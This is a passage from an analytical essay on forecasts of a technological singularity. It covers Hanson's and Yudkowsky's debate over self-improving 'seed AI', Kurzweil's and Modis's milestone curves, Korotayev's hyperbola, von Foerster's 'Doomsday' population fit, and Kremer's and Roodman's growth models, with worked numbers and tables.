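Hanson's objection is therefore not enough to rule out an explosion. With k = 1.5, each design task is 50% harder than the last, in line with his objection, but the total wait only rises from four years to eight. Difficulty has to rise at least as fast as speed to prevent an explosion. Hanson's remark about engineers and Moore's law implies that k is about 2.

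Near that value, small differences in k decide the eventual outcome but are hard to see early on. The series ends after 40 years if k = 1.9 but never ends if k = 2.1. Yet the first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take 16 years in the first case and 25 in the second.

The link to the growth equation is φ = 2 − log₂k, where log₂k is the power to which 2 must be raised to give k. As expected, k = 1 gives φ = 2 and k = 2 gives φ = 1, while k = 3 gives φ of about 0.4. With k = 3, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the rate of progress keeps rising. The rate falls only when k is above 4, which makes φ negative.

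The extropians' definition needs a peak in the future, which no fixed k can produce. Suppose instead that the easy improvements run out gradually, so that k climbs:

| Speed | Harder than the last doubling by | Takes | Rate of progress per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 2 | – | 2 years | 0.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 1.5 times | 1.5 years | 1.3 |
| 4 to 8 | 2 times | 1.5 years | 2.7 |
| 8 to 16 | 3 times | 2.25 years | 3.6 |
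| 16 to 32 | 4 times | 4.5 years | 3.6 |
| 32 to 64 | 6 times | 13.5 years | 2.4 |
| 64 to 128 | 8 times | 54 years | 1.2 |

Percentage growth is fastest while speed rises from 2 to 8, and progress is fastest between 8 and 32. If k stays above 4 from then on, progress is never that fast again, though the machines in this example would eventually reach any speed. A steady increase in difficulty could therefore produce the FAQ's singularity long before the machines reached physical limits.

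### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (1998) responded to the symposium in *Singularity Analysis*. He named Hanson among the people he was answering but argued mostly with More, and he didn't discuss students, factories or Moore's law. More had doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to anything much better, and Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised.

His reply describes a self-improving program, which he called a *seed AI*, with three properties. *Power* is its raw computing capacity. *Efficiency* is how much intelligence it gets out of that power. *Intelligence* determines how well it can optimise its own code. In the short run power hardly changes, but a smarter program writes more efficient code, which makes it smarter again. Power becomes part of this loop only once the program is clever enough to improve circuits or help build nanotechnology.

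Whether the loop runs away depends on how much further improvement each gain produces. Suppose each gain in intelligence leads, through better code, to another r times as large. An initial gain of 1 point then produces a total of 1 + r + r² + …, which is 2 points if r is 0.5 and 10 points if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky gave no such numbers, but his "Transcend Point" is the level at which each gain in intelligence leads to another at least as large, or at least one large enough to keep the loop going. Below that level, the program hits what he called a "bottleneck".

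He expected one serious bottleneck, at architecture. A program that doesn't understand its own overall design can tune its existing parts but can't invent new ones. He cited EURISKO, an earlier AI program by Douglas Lenat that had stopped at about this point because it couldn't program new domains for itself. He thought a seed AI that got past this bottleneck would shoot up through the human level and not stop until it was intelligent enough to build its own infrastructure rapidly. He therefore predicted a long wait followed by a sudden jump, unlike the smooth series in his 1996 essay.

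One of his two main reasons for thinking that the program wouldn't get stuck at the human level was that a machine with human abilities would also keep the advantages of a computer. He imagined Garry Kasparov with the chess computer Deep Blue built into his head, able to examine a million positions in a fraction of a second whenever he wondered about a move. A program with a similar built-in sense for code would program far better than the people who wrote it.

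The other reason is spare capacity. The first seed AI might be so badly written that it needed a hundred times the computing power of a brain. If it then learned to be as efficient as a brain, it could do the same work on 1% of its hardware and use the other 99% to become smarter. Yudkowsky also considered that a well-written program might reach the human level on a tenth of a brain's computing power, have nothing in reserve, and stay there through two or three doublings of hardware. He guessed that such a delay would last at most ten years.

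Yudkowsky even strengthened More's argument. He suggested that because nearly all humans have roughly the same intelligence, perhaps that level is a universal bottleneck where any mind would stop. He admitted that this sounded almost inevitable given his own "Algernon's Law", which states that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. He replied that people don't wire their own brains. Genes do, through a process far less intelligent than a person, so human brains have never been in a self-improving loop and can't show where one would end.

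This is a good answer to More, and it also weakens Hanson's examples from schools and factories. But it doesn't address the easiest-first problem, because a program that rewrites itself would presumably also fix its worst code first. The size of the gains also doesn't determine their timing. A reaction with r above 1 can sustain itself and still be slow if each round of redesign takes much longer than the last. Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about r, and Hanson's is mainly about k.

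Yudkowsky said several times that More could be right, and he called his own claim that architecture would be the last bottleneck "just a guess". In a list of ways people and superintelligences might end up sharing a world, he conceded that a major bottleneck could appear at almost any point on the way up, and rated this "slightly plausible". But in the same entry he called the prospect of fast, gigantic minds with merely human cleverness "improbability verging on blasphemy".

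Yudkowsky also touched on the extropians' definition. He wrote that past a certain point, the reaction either continues forever, reaches infinity in finite time, or dies out at some level unimaginably far above the human one. If it dies out any sooner, "it's an Inflexion Point, not a Singularity Point". In his view, the FAQ's singularity was what would happen if the reaction died out too soon to produce a real one.

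### Growth in jumps

In his symposium comment, Hanson accepted that growth rates seem to have risen with the size of the world economy, and he expected spurts of growth once people could copy minds into computers. He thought the first modifications to such minds would be easy, and that software workers could reproduce much faster than biology allows. But he argued that a gain in intelligence only moves the economy further along a path of acceleration that is thousands of years old, so it gives no reason to expect faster growth than that path already implies.

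In 2000 he instead described this long history as a sequence of exponential *modes*. Hunting, farming and industry each had a characteristic doubling time, each far shorter than the one before. The growth rate stays constant within a mode and jumps when a new one takes over. Difficulty and ability cancel out for a long time, so k is 2, until something such as farming suddenly shortens the doubling time.

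Over a long period, hyperbolic growth and a series of jumps can look much alike, but they lead to different expectations. Suppose, using invented figures, that an economy's doubling time has fallen from 1,000 years to 20. If growth is hyperbolic, the doubling time fell gradually and should still be falling, so a century of growth at a steady rate would count against the theory. If the economy instead jumped from one growth mode to another, a century of steady growth is to be expected and would not indicate whether another jump is near.

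If the pattern of earlier jumps held, the mode after industry would again be much faster than the one before it. Even the two-year doubling time from the 1998 discussion, which Hanson doubted was fast enough for Vinge, would be a large jump by ordinary standards, since an economy growing at 4% a year takes about 18 years to double. But three modes include only two transitions, which are weak evidence for the size of a third, let alone its date.

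The modes also replace the extropians' single event with several transitions. The percentage growth rate jumps at each one and then stays level, so there is no obvious reason to call any one of them *the* singularity. The absolute rate of progress rises throughout, and it immediately increases about tenfold when the doubling time falls from 20 years to two. People in almost every generation could therefore truthfully say that progress had never been faster, but they would be wrong to conclude that it had peaked.

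## Kurzweil's exponential and Modis's S-curve

Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis drew opposite conclusions from the same list of milestones, which runs from the Big Bang to the internet. Modis compiled the list and concluded in 2002 that change had been fastest around 1990 and would now slow down. Kurzweil replotted the data and concluded that progress would keep accelerating. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run patterns in history at the Russian Academy of Sciences, later fitted the data to a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2029. The choice between these curves depends on a few events since the Renaissance, and especially on a 45-year gap between two of them.

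### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil set out his "law of accelerating returns" in a 2001 essay. In Sandberg's summary, an evolutionary process uses the methods it has already produced to create the next ones, so its rate of progress grows exponentially. Kurzweil counts both biological evolution and technology as evolutionary processes. When a technology such as computing becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises exponentially.

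Kurzweil's equations use world knowledge, W, and the speed of computers, V. If V is proportional to W, and the rate of change of knowledge, W', is proportional to V, knowledge grows exponentially. If the resources for computing, N, also grow exponentially, and W' is proportional to N × W, the relative growth rate of knowledge is proportional to N, and the result is a double exponential like Moravec's. Sandberg objects that there is no reason for N to grow independently of W. If more knowledge also makes the world rich enough to afford more computers, N rises with W. In the simplest case, W' is then proportional to W², and the curve has a vertical asymptote.

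According to *The singularity as a phase transition* (Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, 2011), the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book derives hyperbolic growth but dismisses it because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. Yet when Nagy and colleagues examined six historical trends in information technology, five of which go back to the nineteenth century, they found that all six had grown faster than exponentially. A hyperbola usually fitted the trends better than Kurzweil's double exponential.

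According to the last part of the law, growth continues because each method follows an S-curve and a new method takes over as the old one saturates. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes Kurzweil's phrase for this pattern, "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than those before it. Kurzweil's main example is computing, where engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, and transistors took over.

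But a chain of S-curves can have almost any overall shape. If a new method arrives every ten years and raises the ceiling tenfold, the chain is exponential. If each method adds only half as much computing power as the last, the chain levels off. The law therefore also depends on new methods continuing to arrive on time and bring large enough gains, and the evidence that they will is the past record.

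### A threshold in 2045

In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil defines the singularity as the point where technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. He expects this in 2045. He compares it to the event horizon of a black hole but thinks people can still draw useful conclusions about what lies beyond it.

Kurzweil also estimates that the rate of paradigm shifts, or fundamental changes of method, doubles every decade. By this measure, the twentieth century achieved about 20 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and the twenty-first will achieve about 20,000. These figures treat each decade as if it ran entirely at the rate reached at its end. If the rate doubles smoothly, they drop to about 14 and 14,800, but the twenty-first century still has about a thousand times as much progress as the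 twentieth.

Kurzweil's exponential curve has no special point at 2045. The rate of progress would be about 23 times its level in 2000, and it would double again over the next ten years. Kurzweil chose the date because he expects the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He also expects machine intelligence to double every year, so a threshold of a million times would have moved the date to about 2035, and a trillion times to about 2055.

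Kurzweil answers the objection that growth must level off by arguing that particular methods have limits, but that the overall limits are "not very limiting". He calculates that a two-pound computer could in principle do 10^42 calculations a second, ten quadrillion times as many as all human brains together. But he also expects civilisation to reach the limits of computing in the solar system within this century. If growth stays exponential until then, computing there will grow fastest just before growth stops, at some date after 2045.

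Expansion to other stars might then bring even faster growth. Kurzweil thinks that intelligence could fill the universe within a couple of centuries if wormholes let travellers get around the speed of light. Even without wormholes, expansion in all directions would bring more new stars within reach every year. Kurzweil's singularity is therefore compatible with the Extropian FAQ's. On his account, the time of fastest progress comes after 2045, perhaps long after.

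### Modis's milestones

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, collected 302 dates from thirteen lists of major events. The lists included the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History, and a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, to which Modis added the dates. Only Boyer and Modis had tried to name the 25 most significant events in the history of the universe. Modis sorted all the dates into time bins that were wider further back in the past, choosing the widths so that each bin contained one cluster. This gave him 28 "canonical" milestones.

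To measure how much each milestone changed the world, Modis defined its importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important because they were the most important events in history. The complexity a milestone adds is therefore inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. Modis did not measure complexity separately, so his data consist entirely of gaps between dates.

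Modis fitted two curves to these values, using the number of the milestone instead of the calendar year as his measure of time. One was an exponential. The other was the bell-shaped curve that describes the rate of progress on a logistic curve. Here are the gaps that his two formulas imply, next to the gaps between his canonical dates:

| After the milestone of | Actual gap | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
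| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renaissance, printing | 316 years | 276 years | 210 years |
| Industrial revolution | 123 years | 130 years | 108 years |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 50 years | 61 years | 62 years |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 45 years | 29 years | 42 years |
| Internet, human genome | not yet known | 13 years | 38 years |

Modis preferred the logistic, giving it a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential. Each figure is the chance that random errors would produce a fit at least this poor if the curve were correct. It is not the probability that the curve is right, and 30% is too high to rule out the exponential. The logistic's main advantage is in fitting the 45-year gap before the internet, for which the exponential predicts 29 years.

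That gap is the weakest part of the data. Of the other twelve lists, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century at all, so Modis largely supplied the recent dates himself, and he assigned them an arbitrary margin of error. Counting the personal computer as a milestone in about 1975 would have split the 45 years into gaps of 25 and 20 years and removed the sign of a slowdown.

On the logistic curve, change is fastest at milestone 27.89, or about 1990. Because the curve is symmetrical, Modis inferred that the universe was roughly halfway through its life, with another 15 billion years to go. He also saw seven smaller S-curves in the data, from the formation of the galaxy to the rise of science. Kurzweil also described a chain of S-curves, but Modis's chain adds up to one large S-curve.

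Modis also had a common-sense argument against the exponential. On his exponential curve, all future milestones would arrive in less than 26 years, so people already in middle age would live to see all the change that could ever happen. This limit arises because his curve is exponential in the *number* of milestones. Each gap between milestones is 47% as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into about 25 years, which makes the curve a hyperbola in calendar time. Any hyperbola gives this kind of absurd result close to its asymptote. A curve that is exponential in calendar time has no such limit, so the argument doesn't count against Kurzweil's steady doubling every decade.

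### How the forecasts fared

In 2002 Modis counted the gap to the next milestone from 2000, and expected the next three milestones in about 2038, 2083 and 2152. He later counted from the internet milestone of 1995 instead, which gave earlier dates of 2033, 2078 and 2146. The exponential fit put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021.

When Modis published *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* in 2020, three of the milestones predicted by the exponential were due, and he had seen none of them. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, which grew out of a talk he gave in September 2021, he reported that all five were due and that he had still seen none. Kurzweil's doubling every decade does no better by this count. If it is set to produce one milestone between 1950 and 1995, it predicts five more by 2020.

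The test's weakness is that Modis decided what counted as a milestone. When a woman told him that Facebook was as important as the internet, he asked whether people a thousand years from now would know what either of them was. The question is fair, but it applies equally to the internet, which was on his list.

The logistic forecast was also wrong. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. It came 28 years after the previous milestone, whereas the logistic had predicted 38 years and the exponential 13. He drew up a new list of 14 milestones in human history from 128 dates, including some that ChatGPT had suggested and he had checked. The new fit moved the peak from about 1990 to roughly the present and put the next milestone between 2050 and 2052.

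No gap between milestones in the new list is longer than the one before it, and the last three are 46, 46 and 28 years. The slowdown Modis expects appears only in the extrapolated part of his curve. If the next milestone arrives well before 2050, he will have to move the peak again.

Modis has also changed what the curve's height represents. In 2002 it was the rate at which complexity grows, so complexity would keep rising after the peak, only more slowly. In the later papers it is complexity itself, which will therefore fall after the peak. Modis bases this on an analogy with cream in a cup of coffee, which forms complicated swirls halfway through mixing but is easy to describe before and after. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he admits that the analogy holds only qualitatively and calls the milestone method a heuristic. Only the 2002 version concerns the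 time of fastest progress, which is the meaning of "singularity" under which Sandberg lists Modis beside the FAQ.

### Korotayev's hyperbola

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, went back to the original 28 milestones. Following the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, he turned each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 50 years becomes 0.02 milestones a year. The best fit was

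milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. The wait for the next milestone is therefore always about half the time left until 2029. Two thousand years before that date, milestones come about once in a thousand years, and two hundred years before it, about once a century. Panov had compiled a different list from different sources, and it gave almost the same curve, with an asymptote in 2027.

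Korotayev criticised Kurzweil for calling this pattern exponential, since an exponential has no singularity. Korotayev's own equation closely resembles the curve that Modis had called exponential and rejected. Each gap in Korotayev's version is 51% as long as the one before, compared with 47% in the curve Modis rejected.

The fit's R² of 0.999 (a perfect fit would be 1) is less impressive than it looks, because the dates span eight powers of ten and on that scale even large errors in single gaps hardly matter. The method may also have produced some of the regularity, because Modis chose bins that widen into the past and contain one cluster each. The old milestones also barely constrain the date of the asymptote. Moving it from 2029 to 2129 would change the time between the invention of writing and the asymptote by only 2%.

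The recent milestones are a better test. Starting from the internet in 1995, the equation predicts further milestones in about 2012, 2020 and 2024, and another before the end of 2026. Modis counts only one since 1995, AI in 2023. He may be a strict judge, but on his evidence milestones are already arriving more slowly than the hyperbola predicts.

This isn't necessarily a problem for Korotayev, who saw no reason to expect an enormous acceleration around 2029. He thought the date more likely marks an inflection point, after which global evolution slows down for the long term. Such a slowdown doesn't follow from the equation, because a hyperbolic trend can break without progress slowing down. But world population growth did slow after following a similar hyperbola, which makes Korotayev's reading plausible.

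### Memory and the view from 1800

All of these curves could partly reflect the fact that people know more about recent events than distant ones. This alone might make milestones appear to cluster near the present. In a 2012 book chapter, Modis suggested, over his editor's vehement objections, that there might be no acceleration at all.

If such a bias leads people to remember about as many events from 10 to 100 years ago as from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and so on back, their list will follow a hyperbola with its asymptote at the date they wrote it. Modis published his list in 2002 and the fitted asymptote is 2029, so memory may not be the whole explanation. But the difference between the two dates again depends on the last few milestones.

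When Modis returned to the objection in 2025, he replied that people don't forget events of the highest importance, and that his fit depends mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance. The reply is reasonable, though it means the forecast rests mostly on six events. A bias in the opposite direction could affect those six. If people need decades to recognise a milestone, recent gaps will look too long and progress will seem to have peaked when it hasn't. Modis thinks this unlikely because people recognised the internet and AI at once, but these two examples don't show that people recognise every milestone quickly.

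Kevin Kelly, who writes the blog The Technium, raised another objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*. An exponential curve seems about to turn vertical wherever the chart ends. After another doubling the curve is twice as high, but it looks the same once the chart is rescaled to fit the page. Kelly imagined Benjamin Franklin plotting Kurzweil's chart of major events in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was happening right then.

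Kelly is right about exponentials, so their steepness can't be used to date anything. His objection doesn't affect Kurzweil's date of 2045, which he derived from a threshold, or a hyperbola, whose asymptote stays at the same date. With Korotayev's equation, an observer in 1800 would have expected the next milestone in about 110 years and could have calculated that the asymptote was more than two centuries away. But that observer would have used a list written in 1800, probably full of eighteenth-century events that nobody now includes, and might well have calculated that a singularity was near.

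At least one early forecaster expected the fastest progress to come after his own time. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling of coal output and extended the pattern to human thought. Writing in 1909, he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Two curves with different ceilings

Perfect data would remove the problems of memory and selection, but would not show where an S-curve will bend. The table below compares two logistic curves. One starts at 1, with a growth rate of about 7% a year and a ceiling of 100. The other starts at 1.05, grows by about 6.4% a year at first, and has a ceiling of 1,000.

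| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| 40 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| 50 | 25.1 | 25.8 |
| 60 | 40 | 48 |
| 70 | 58 | 88 |
| 100 | 92 | 399 |

The two curves stay within about 5% of each other for fifty years. Nobody could tell in year 50 which curve the world was on if measurements were no more accurate than that. Yet progress on the lower curve is fastest only 16 years later, in year 66, at 1.75 units a year, and progress on the higher curve is fastest in year 106, at about 16 units a year.

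The exponential and the logistic separate clearly only in the last decade or so before the logistic reaches its midpoint. A logistic fitted any earlier will give a date for the peak, but that date will depend heavily on small errors in the latest figures. Modis had a warning of this in 2002, when a reviewer pointed him to Richard Coren's list of 13 evolutionary transitions. A logistic also fitted that list excellently, with its midpoint in about 1860. Modis called this exceptionally good agreement with his own date of 1990, though he conceded it must be partly luck.

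## World population and output

Population is easier to measure than milestones, and its growth has clearly passed its peak by both of the usual measures. Percentage growth peaked in about 1968, and the number of people added each year peaked about two decades later. Before the first peak, world population had followed a hyperbola for so long that three engineers used the curve to calculate a date for doomsday.

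### A hyperbola with a date

In *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population for dates from the time of Christ to 1958. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers follow a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his co-authors suspected that this fails for a species that can communicate. People form coalitions, and a large coalition may cope with nature better than a small one. The three therefore let the growth rate rise with population instead of falling. (The 2019 essay on the "cancelled" singularity puts inventors into this model, but the 1960 paper relies on cooperation.)

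Their best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until doomsday, when N becomes infinite. The exponent is so close to 1 that halving the time left roughly doubles the population. In terms of the growth equation X' = gX^φ, φ is about 2. The typical error was about 7%.

The fit put doomsday at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, with a margin of five and a half years either way, so naming a day was a joke. The 13th was a Friday and also von Foerster's birthday, according to UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020). But the paper was partly serious. Pessimists at the time expected population to outrun the food supply. Von Foerster and colleagues replied that technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations and would probably do so for three more, so people's great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death."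 The paper recommended holding the average family to just above two children.

The table compares the formula with later estimates. Those up to 1990 come from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1500 | 0.36 billion | 0.43 billion |
| 1800 | 0.83 billion | 0.90 billion |
| 1900 | 1.48 billion | 1.63 billion |
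| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2021 | 31 billion | about 8 billion |

For early October 2026, five weeks before doomsday, the formula gives a population of 1.7 trillion. Even then, people would hardly be squeezed together, since the formula reaches one person per square metre of land only about eleven hours before doomsday.

Limits on human reproduction would have ended this growth earlier. Even if every woman had one baby a year and nobody died, population would grow by only about 50% a year, a rate the formula passes in 2024. Population stopped following the curve decades before the curve came near this limit.

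The departure was hard to see at first from the size of the population alone. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, about halfway from the paper to doomsday, there were still more people than the formula predicted. Percentage growth had by then been falling for a quarter of a century.

### The two peaks

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts the peak of percentage growth at 2.1% a year in 1968. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* gives the same figure for 1970. Kremer's population estimates show how the two measures then parted:

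| Decade | Growth per year | People added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1940s | 1.28% | 303 million |
| 1950s | 1.82% | 503 million |
| 1960s | 2.02% | 674 million |
| 1970s | 1.86% | 757 million |
| 1980s | 1.81% | 883 million |

In the 1970s percentage growth was already falling, but the world had never added people so fast.

The second peak, in the number of people added each year, followed soon afterwards, probably around 1990. The world added an average of 88 million people a year in the 1980s, but no more than 86 million a year between 1990 and 2021, as the population grew from 5.3 billion to about 8 billion. This second peak is the relevant one under the Extropian FAQ's standard, which concerns the rate rather than the percentage.

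Population did not simply run into a fixed limit of the kind described by X' = gX²(1 − X/K), the equation for hyperbolic growth with a ceiling K. The equation predicts the correct order of the peaks, but it also predicts that percentage growth peaks at half the ceiling. About 3.5 billion people were alive when percentage growth peaked in 1968, which would put the ceiling at about 7 billion, and the world has already passed that.

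### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for both the hyperbolic growth and its end. His basic model quantifies the FAQ's feedback loop. It assumes that land is fixed and that population adjusts until income is just high enough to keep the population steady, so better technology leads to more people rather than higher incomes. It also assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something, so doubling the population doubles the percentage rate at which technology improves.

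This depends on an unusual property of ideas, which economists call *nonrivalry*. Two farmers can't use the same plough at once, but any number can use the idea of a plough. The cost of inventing it is the same however many people benefit.

In symbols, if p is population and A is the level of technology, then A'/A = gp. If labour accounts for a share α of output and land for the rest, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, which gives

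p'/p = gp/(1 − α)

Kremer thought one-third was a generous estimate for land's share. At that share, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. The population growth rate is proportional to population, so the curve is a hyperbola with φ = 2, like von Foerster's.

To test the model, Kremer compared population with its growth rate over 37 periods, starting a million years ago. On average, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. He also showed that the acceleration began long before modern industry. Growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 B.C. to 10,000 B.C., about 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. The oldest figures are guesses, but early growth would still be tiny even if they contained large errors.

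A correlation like this doesn't prove that people cause the progress. Technology might have sped up by itself, with each invention making the next one easier, and population might have followed. Kremer calculated that this would require an exponent φ of about 4, which means that each doubling of the level of technology would make its growth rate eight times as high. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War without any such increase in its growth rate.

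His other test used places that had lost contact with each other. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 B.C., rising seas cut the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead by the time Columbus sailed. Kremer set the strength of the loop to match the Old World in 1500 and then calculated the other densities:

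| Region | People per km² in 1500 | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old World | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by size. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australia had neither farms nor cities. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which is much smaller still, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that five regions would fall into this order by chance once in 120 times.

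This test is clever but weaker than those odds suggest. Larger regions also tend to have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which would produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors had no effect. The model's population density for the Americas is also less than a sixth of the estimated density. To match the Old World, Kremer needed a feedback loop more than six times as strong as the one he had found in the population data.

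### What broke the loop

In the basic model, nobody gets richer, because population grows immediately to match each invention. Kremer's fuller version limits how fast population can grow, since raising children takes time. Inventions come faster and faster, so technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, and incomes rise.

A small rise in income leads to more surviving children when incomes are low, but fewer when they are high. Kremer cites several possible reasons, including that parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time on children, and that people with more education tend to have fewer children. Once average income passes the turning point, population growth slows. The rise in income therefore broke the loop that had produced it, much as Stent expected progress to remove the desire for more progress. The loop could break without a famine or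 a shortage of land.

The break in population growth need not mean a peak in technology. If the basic research equation holds, technology grows at a percentage rate that depends on how many people there are, so it keeps speeding up for as long as the population increases. But economic growth after the war did not speed up in this way. Kremer also considered a version by the economist Charles Jones, in which ideas become harder to find. With postwar growth rates put into it, his figures imply roughly

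A' = g p^1.2 A^0.4

If technology is growing at 2% a year when the population stops changing, its growth rate falls to 0.9% a century later, but the rate of progress is about 70% higher than at the start. The rate of progress keeps rising because the exponent on A is above 0, so there is still no time of fastest progress.

If the population instead shrinks by 1% a year from the same starting point, progress is fastest at the outset, and technology never exceeds about 3.2 times its starting level. Low birth rates alone could then produce a singularity as the FAQ defines it. This assumes that only people have ideas, which is not the case in forecasts of automated research.

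### Roodman's fit to world output

Once population stopped growing hyperbolically, total output was the obvious place to look for hyperbolic growth, since richer people produce more even if they have fewer children. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series, in 1990 dollars, starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so for most of that time the series largely tracks population.

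Earlier writers had mostly drawn a smooth curve through such numbers. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, wanted a model that allowed for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Put informally, it is

growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is output, s and δ are constants, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B were 0, growth would be exponential apart from the shocks. Roodman's estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The first term therefore rises by almost half each time output doubles, and φ is about 1.55.

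Shocks have lasting effects in this model, so an early plague can delay everything that comes after it. Roodman ran 10,000 simulated histories from the same start in 10,000 BCE. Some reached the explosion thousands of years before others, and the median explosion date was 1527. The real series fit the model well, staying mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

If the projection starts instead from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance of avoiding infinity came out at about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity merely possible.

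That figure assumes that the model is right, and Roodman's test gives reasons to doubt it. He repeatedly fitted the model to the data up to some date and checked how surprising the next observation was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predicted range, while all four observations since 1990 have been low. If the model were correct, high and low observations would be mixed at random, rather than three high ones in a row followed by a run of low ones. The nineteenth century looks more like one of Hanson's jumps between growth modes than random variation around a smooth curve.

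The simple hyperbola that Roodman drew through his data implies that output should have risen about 2.5-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. This sizable shortfall could be temporary, or it could be the start of a lasting departure from the curve, like that of population after 1968.

### How Roodman reads the infinity

Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable, so over the long run it tends to shoot up or crash instead of growing steadily. He doesn't expect infinite output in 2047 or any other year.

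Roodman's main reason comes from economic theory. In the standard model, which goes back to Robert Solow, output depends on labour, capital and technology. People reinvest part of the output in capital, but technology improves at a fixed rate that the model doesn't explain. This fixed rate keeps growth steady. If people can also invest in technology, growth speeds up. Roodman gives an example in which every input starts at 1 and output is 1 a year. In the first generation, investment doubles every input. Twice as many workers and machines, each twice as productive, make four times as much. The next generation therefore has four times as much to invest, which triples its inputs and raises output ninefold, from 4 to 36.

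Solow joked about such models that saying a quantity will eventually pass any limit is different from saying it will pass any stated limit "before Christmas".

Roodman argues that steady growth needs more explanation than acceleration, because acceleration follows easily from the theory and steady growth appears only when economists assume it. Yet output per person in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and nobody has an equally simple explanation for that. He considers population growth the most sensible candidate, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without slowing the growth of output per person.

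*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a reply by one of his colleagues, helps explain why growth has not sped up since 1880. If ideas get harder to find, even steady growth requires an ever larger population of researchers. Models with this assumption can also produce the earlier acceleration, as long as higher output leads to more people. On this view, the long hyperbolic trend depended on output raising population, which it no longer does, and extending the trend to 2047 assumes that something will restore or replace that effect. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible candidate.

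He also tried adding natural resources that the economy uses up. The simulated economy still exploded, but the explosion drained the resources and output then collapsed. Such a path has a time of fastest progress shortly before the crash. He presents this as a demonstration that a model can match past acceleration without going to infinity, not as a forecast.

Most economists expect neither outcome. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding cites reviews of long-range projections which conclude that growth will probably keep declining in most countries. Roodman accepts that current trends suggest world growth of 2.5% a year or less. He offers his extrapolation to check that view rather than replace it.

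### Atoms and compound interest

Even steady growth cannot last very long if output has a limit. Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, considered an economy that doubles every 15 years. After ten thousand years it would be 10^200 times its present size. The galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support an economy equal to that of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, made the sum more cautious. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, assumed growth of only 2% a year, which doubles output about every 35 years. In 8,200 years there is time for 234 doublings:

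1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

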